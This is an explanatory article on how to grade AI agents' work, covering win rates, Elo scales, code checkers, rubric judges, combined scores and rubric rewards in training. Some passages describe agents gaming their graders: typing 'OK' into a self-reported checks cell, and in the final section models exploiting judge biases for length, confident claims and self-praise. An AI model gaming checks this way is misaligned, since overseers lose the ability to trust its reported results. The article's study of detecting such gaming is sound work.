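A win rate doesn't show whether the winning work is good enough to use, and it counts all losses the same, though some of the losing work may still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had a second group of experts rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's. In about 29% of the ratings, the experts judged the work bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, they thought the model should have won. In the remaining half or so, they judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's.

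The difference matters when somebody uses a win rate to estimate savings. GPT-5 produced deliverables about 90 times faster than the professionals, but an expert has to review each one. The paper assumes that the expert redoes the whole task whenever the model's work doesn't win:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

With the paper's averages, this is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, compared with 404 minutes without the model, so the expert works only 1.12 times as fast. The estimate is too pessimistic about losing deliverables that were still acceptable, but too optimistic about catastrophic mistakes, which it counts like any other loss, and about wins over poor human deliverables.

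An evaluator can ask directly whether a result is usable. CoArena does this in part with its "both unacceptable" option, and the maintainers in METR's study had to accept or reject each patch. *Remote Labor Index* reports two results, an automation rate from comparisons with a human's work and an Elo rating that also uses comparisons between models. The Elo rating can show progress among models that all still fall short of the human.

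Two results can also share an error. If both agents add the merger's savings to revenue instead of subtracting them from costs, both forecasts are wrong, and the judge will choose by some other quality, such as the clarity of the memo. The vote correctly identifies the better deliverable, but the leaderboard doesn't show that both are wrong. Shared errors are more likely when the agents use related models, and the judge is more likely to miss them if it is a model that makes the same mistakes. GDPval's human deliverable gives some protection, because the expert may notice the discrepancy when comparing an agent's workbook with a professional's correct one.

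Finally, ratings from different pools don't share a scale. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives Elo ratings for eight programs that play Atari games, with the weakest, DQN, set at 0. The best, Rainbow, was rated 424. A second list added a human player and a random one, and set the random player at 0. Rainbow was rated 1049 on that list, although its play hadn't changed. Most of the increase comes from moving the zero point, which is harmless, but the gap between Rainbow and DQN also shrank from 424 points to 391 because the new opponents affected the fit.

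The first version of GDPval-AA used one judge, Gemini 3 Pro. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2 led that version with a rating of 1428. On the current scale, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is fixed at 1600. The higher rating doesn't show that DeepSeek's model is better, because the opponents, the judges and the fixed point have all changed. To compare the two models, a tester would have to enter both in the same pool or have each face the same opponents under the same judges.

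## Choosing and combining the three kinds of grading

Each grading method takes some work to set up and makes its own kind of mistake. The table compares checkers, rubrics marked by a model judge, and preferences between two results. Rows with an asterisk are judgements, and the others draw on published measurements or descriptions by people who build graders.

| | Checker | Rubric | Preference |
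|---|---|---|---|
| Needed before the first run | A program for each task and an environment that resets | Expert criteria and a judge tested against human verdicts | A second result for each task and someone to compare the two |
| Cost of grading one run | Microseconds of computing for a simple check | About $0.40 to $3.40 for a banking task | Nearly two hours of an expert's time in GDPval, much less with a model |
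| Repeatability | Same verdict for the same input | Verdicts vary, and change with the judge's model | Single votes often disagree, but averages are steadier |
| Coverage | Only what the rule tests | Only the listed criteria, which may need interpretation | Anything the judge notices |
| Typical error | Rejects good work in an unexpected form | Misreads a file, or misses a fault that no criterion names | Responds to order, length or polish |
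| Ease of audit* | High: read the code and run it again | Medium: compare each verdict with the work | Low: repeat the comparison |
| Fitness for training* | Good, if the check is hard to game | Usable, but needs watching | Poor without a great many votes |

The microseconds figure comes from *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026), where a model's verdict is put at seconds plus the price of the tokens. The rubric costs are Dücker and colleagues' totals divided by their 24 runs. For training, Ishmam and Marino recommend checkers but warn that they are brittle when written carelessly. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object to preferences because a model trained to imitate people's choices needs many comparisons and tends to pick up superficial habits, such as favouring longer answers.

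How often a team will use the grader matters as much as any row in the table. To choose between two agents once, a team can have a colleague compare 20 pairs of results without writing any rules, but a checker is worth writing if the team will grade thousands of runs. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, which is few enough for someone to read every doubtful verdict.

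### Ten requirements for a company valuation

Most professional deliverables have more than one kind of requirement. Suppose a director asks an agent for a workbook and a one-page memo that value a food company. The usual method is discounted cash flow. As *MBABench* (2026) describes it, the analyst forecasts the cash the company will generate and converts it to today's money with a discount rate that reflects the risk. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the company will generate $10 million next year and that amount then grows by 2% a year forever, a 9% discount rate gives a value of $10 million ÷ (0.09 − 0.02) = $143 million. An 8% rate gives $167 million, and both rates may be defensible.

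Here is one way to divide the grading. The assignments are judgements, and another author might move a few of them.

| Requirement | Grader | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The workbook opens and has the requested tabs | Code | The names are exact |
| 2025 revenue matches the annual accounts | Code | There is one right figure in a labelled cell |
| The value changes when the discount rate changes | Code | A program can enter a new rate and recalculate |
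| The memo and the workbook give the same value | Rubric | The memo may round the figure or give a range |
| The forecast subtracts spending on equipment | Rubric | Workbooks can lay this out in many ways |
| The comparison companies are in a similar business | Rubric | An expert can state the standard but not list every good choice |
| The company's documents support the growth rate | Rubric | Somebody has to read the evidence |
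| The memo warns that one customer provides 40% of sales | Rubric | The fact is fixed but the wording isn't |
| The assumptions make sense together | Preference | Many combinations are reasonable |
| The memo helps the director decide | Preference | Directors recognise this more easily than they can define it |

Code can also check many of the criteria in real banking rubrics. Dücker and colleagues had a model sort their 2,464 criteria by the kind of check each one needs. About 38% concern a stated number, an exact label, or the presence of a section or file, which code can often test. Another 21% require the grader to recalculate a figure, which code can do if it can find the inputs. Visual style accounts for 16%.

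A program can't verify some requirements that look checkable, because the agent writes the data the program would read. For "Every assumption has a source", a program can look for empty cells in the source column, but it would miss documents that don't support the agent's numbers. Checking that "The checks tab shows no errors" is even less reliable, because the agent may have typed "OK" into the cell itself. Rhodes gives a similar example of a credit agent whose rules forbid it to set `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's consent. The agent writes that field, so a check that reads it shows only what the agent recorded.

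Other requirements are vague until someone tightens the instruction:

| Original instruction | Tightened instruction |
|---|---|
| Keep the memo short | Write no more than 400 words |
| Use a sensible discount rate | Use 9% |
| Show how much the value depends on the assumptions | Add a table of values for discount rates of 8%, 9% and 10% |

One criterion in *FrontierFinance* (2026) combines three requirements. To earn all 10 points, a memo must use the specified bullet-point format, have no factual errors, and be good enough that "a senior partner could read it in 15-20 minutes and make a decision". Code could test the format and a rubric could cover the errors, but more precise wording would not turn the last requirement, the one the partner cares about, into a rule.

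Tightening a task makes grading easier by taking work away from the agent. A director who has to supply the discount rate has already done some of the analysis that the agent was meant to do. An agent that calculates correctly at 9% might have chosen 4% on its own, and nobody could tell from its result on the tightened task. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this trade-off deliberately. Its 100 office tasks are graded entirely by code, and it leaves out subjective requirements that couldn't be evaluated reliably, but keeps the users' informal phrasing where possible.

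A less drastic option is to leave the request alone and have the rubric accept a range of answers, such as any discount rate from 7% to 11% that the memo justifies. This is fair only if competent analysts would stay within the range without being told. Anthropic's rule is that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks.

### Can a model sort the requirements?

An author can sort ten requirements by hand, but a bank's agent may face thousands of regulatory rules, and someone or something must choose between code and a model judge each time the agent acts. Rhodes gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. A system that sends the dates to a model judge wastes a little money, while one that sends "material" to code certifies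 compliance that nobody has assessed, and the verdict doesn't show the mistake.

*Not Self-Decidable* tests whether language models can tell these cases apart. Rhodes collected 832 single conditions from six sources. Two sources were deliberately easy, one with instructions that a program can verify and one with open-ended prompts. The other four were the EU AI Act, guidance from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, the rules of a working credit agent, and an artificial set with known labels. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each had to say whether a fixed procedure could settle each condition or whether it needed judgement.

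The models agreed almost perfectly on the easy sources, with kappa between 0.92 and 0.99, but on the 231 conditions from regulatory texts kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o classified 41 of the regulatory conditions as checkable by code, and Llama classified 145. On the credit agent's 73 conditions, GPT-4o chose code more often than Llama, 62 times to 48, so a developer couldn't rely on the same model to be the more cautious one each time. All four models leaned towards code on the credit agent's rules. Of the 24 conditions that needed judgement, GPT-4o assigned 71% to code and Opus, the most careful, assigned 29%.

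Rhodes then tried several remedies:

- **Unanimity.** Accepting a condition for code only if all four models agreed was right 97% of the time on regulatory text, but it found only 21% of the conditions that code could settle. On the credit agent's rules it accepted 41 conditions and was wrong about 7.
- **Testing the check itself.** A second procedure wrote each check and accepted it only if it read data that the agent couldn't alter, responded when that data changed, and gave the same result when the record was reworded. It accepted 20 of the credit agent's conditions and was wrong about 3. The error rate barely improved, and the method missed the target that Rhodes had set for it.
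- **More detailed instructions.** With worked examples, the models agreed on 71 more of the regulatory conditions, but they were right about only 58% of those. Answering "code" every time would have been right about 75%.

The study has important limits. A language model supplied the reference labels for the regulatory texts. When a person sorted 53 FINRA rules instead, the models still disagreed with one another, but all of them erred on the cautious side, so whether models lean in opposite directions may depend on how finely the rules are divided. The credit agent's results come from 73 conditions in one system, and the figures of 71% and 29% come from only 24 of those. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are old models, and the only reasoning model tested was a small one, so the best models of late 2026 might do considerably better. A benchmark's author can use a model to propose which requirements to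 check with code, but a person should review the list and try each check on a plausible wrong answer.

### Gates, weighted sums and separate scores

Once each requirement has a grader, the verdicts have to be combined or reported side by side. In a gate, the deliverable must pass certain checks before anything else counts. OmegaUse-OfficeVal uses this formula:

score = *U* × max(0, points earned − points lost) ÷ points available

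*U* is 1 if the file passes every usability check, such as whether it opens and can be edited, and 0 otherwise. The agent loses points for damage that the user would have to repair. If an agent earns 12 of 20 points and loses 4 for damage, its score is 40%, or 0 if the file won't open. All of these checks are code, but the usability checks can also be run before a model judge, to avoid spending money on grading unusable files.

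The formula is severe. At least two office workers attempted each task, and the best submission for each task averaged only 27.8 out of 100, with 29% of these submissions scoring zero. A zero is hard to interpret because it can mean that the file was unusable or that it was usable but penalties cancelled its credit.

A weighted sum lets a high score on one part make up for a low score on another. *EvoCowork* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 240 office tasks. On those where appearance matters, code supplies 70% of the score and a model judge that looks at the pages supplies 30%. In WorkBuddy Bench Office (*Reward Engine*, 2026), code supplies 70% to 95% of the score, depending on the task, and a run passes with 80 points. When code supplies 80% or more, an agent can pass without any points from the judge.

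The choice between a gate and a sum can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents complete the valuation, code runs ten checks, and a judge marks the rest out of 100:

| | Checks passed | Judge's mark | Sum (70% code, 30% judge) | Gate, then judge's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 of 10 | 40 | 82 | 40 |
| Agent B | 9 of 10 | 95 | 91.5 | 0 |

Agent B wins if the scores are summed, and agent A wins if the checks are used as a gate. Which result is right depends on the check that B missed. If B typed in the final value, so that it doesn't change with the discount rate, the director can't test other assumptions and the gate is reasonable. If B only misnamed a tab, the gate rejects the better valuation for a minor error. A gate should therefore contain only checks whose failure makes the work useless, and those checks need especially careful testing.

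A weakness of the sum is that the agents' ranking can depend on the weight, even when the two valuations stay the same. Agent A overtakes agent B once code supplies more than about 85% of the score, which is within the range WorkBuddy Bench Office uses.

Reporting the scores separately avoids this problem. A reader who sees 100% and 40 for agent A, and 90% and 95 for agent B, can apply their own priorities. Liu and colleagues keep both scores as well as the total. OSWorld 2.0 combines code and model verdicts into a single score but limits the model judge to half of any task. Separate scores don't produce a single ranking, however, and people who quote the results will often choose the score they prefer.

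### State checks for actions and a judge for answers

*REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, divides the grading by type of task. The benchmark has 112 tasks on copies of 11 well-known websites, including Airbnb and Gmail. When an agent has to change something, code compares the browser's local storage, where each copy keeps its data, before and after the run and requires an exact match on every listed value. When the agent has to find information, a model judge compares its answer with a rubric for that task. Some tasks require both, such as buying an item and then reporting the final cost, and the agent passes these only if it passes both checks.

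The division matches the strengths of the two methods, but it works less well when an action contains free text. In one task, the agent books a stay in London and sends the landlord a message that mentions the previous visit. Exact matching suits the booking but not the message.

*WAREX* (2025), a study of how web agents cope with unreliable conditions, used REAL's model judge on all 112 tasks, on the grounds that the judge was more accurate than the storage check. Reading stored data therefore doesn't guarantee a better verdict, because the listed values still have to allow every acceptable result.

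### When the checker and the judge disagree

Running two graders on the same requirement takes more work, but their disagreements show where to look for faults. When they disagree, a person has to open the file to find out why. If the checker passes a workbook that the judge rejects, the check may be too weak or the judge may have misread a cell. If the checker fails a workbook that the judge accepts, the check may be too narrow or a confidently worded memo may have misled the judge.

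Anthropic describes a run worth reviewing in this way. Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight in a customer service benchmark and found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the evaluation as written, although the customer got a better result than the task's author had planned. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues systematically used disagreements between experts and grading code to improve the code. Experts scored finished work item by item, the team compared their scores with the code's, and coding agents and experts revised the code until the two sets of scores were close. OpenComputer repaired its checkers in a similar way, with a model in place of the experts.

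Agreement with a judge is weaker evidence for a check than it seems. Rhodes tried accepting a check only if it always matched a reference judge on a set of test cases. Among conditions where the judge's verdict varied, 67% of those with accepted checks were suitable for code, hardly more than the 62% overall. A checker built to match a judge can copy the judge's mistakes, so people should also review some runs on which the two agree.

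EvoCowork's audit shows why one kind of test isn't enough. Liu and colleagues submitted empty files to see whether the graders gave them zero, and also had three people rate 60 real outputs of each kind:

| Type of task | Empty file scored zero | Average gap from human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Presentations | 100% of tasks | 9.6 points |
| Documents | 88% | 8.5 points |
| Several file types | 100% | 7.4 points |
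| Spreadsheets | 45% | 3.8 points |

The spreadsheet graders did worst on empty files, giving some of them credit and others a negative score, but they agreed most with people on real work. The presentation graders agreed least with people, though they never rewarded an empty file. A team that tested only with empty files, or only for agreement with people, would have repaired the wrong grader first.

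### When the grade trains the agent

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The reward is verifiable if a program can compute it, for example by running unit tests. A rubric reward comes from a judge's assessment of the attempt against written criteria. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is the simplest case of a rubric, with one criterion that code can check.

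A pass-or-fail reward often teaches nothing. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each task several times and learns from how each attempt compares with the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If every attempt fails a pass-or-fail check, all the rewards are equal and the model has nothing to learn from. With a 10% chance of success and eight independent attempts, this happens 43% of the time (0.9⁸). A finer score can still distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to rewrite search queries. Its reward combined an automatic retrieval score with a rubric distilled from about 100 expert-graded examples. The rewards differed within 44% of groups of attempts, compared with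 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward. The retrieval score also gave partial credit, so the rubric doesn't account for all of the improvement.

Gunjal and colleagues compared several rewards by training a model on medical questions and testing it on 1,000 others, with criteria that physicians had written:

| Reward during training | Test score |
|---|---|
| A judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| An overall mark from a judge that also saw a reference answer | 31.7% |
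| A mark guided by a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A mark guided by a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A mark guided by a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped, but a reference answer alone achieved about two thirds of their gain over the plain overall mark. In all three rubric rows, the judge read the criteria and then gave one mark from 1 to 10. Adding up separate verdicts with fixed weights worked less well overall in the paper's main comparison. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the medical test in that comparison, so part of the gain there could come from learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. A model trained on science rubrics also improved on multiple-choice questions, by up to a relative 7%, which is harder to explain that way. All of these results come from single answers to questions,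 not long tasks with tools.

Rubric rewards are more expensive for agents. Grading a thousand tasks once, with 16 attempts each, would cost about $6,500 with Gandalf, the cheapest grader in the banking study. *Agent-R²* (2026) describes training a small model to produce office files. It rejects a tool-using judge as too inefficient for training and instead uses a model that reads the finished files. This saves time but gives up some of the evidence that makes a rubric verdict reliable.

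The larger danger is that training searches for the judge's weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise raises some scores and lowers others, so it mostly averages out over many attempts, but bias does not. If the judge gives higher scores to long answers or confident claims of success, the model can raise its reward by supplying them, even if its work stays the same or gets worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote lengthy praise of their own answers to get higher scores from the judge. Checkers have similar biases, such as accepting any file that contains the right number.

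Several defences exist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports a study in which combining verifiable rewards for questions with fixed answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty criteria before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes randomly omitting some criteria at each training step so that the rubric keeps changing.

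*Rubric Dropout* also describes a way to detect the problem. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from another model family grades the same answers as the training judge. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge is stricter. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably learning to score well with the training judge without giving better answers. The stronger judge can also be wrong, so people still need to read some of the answers.
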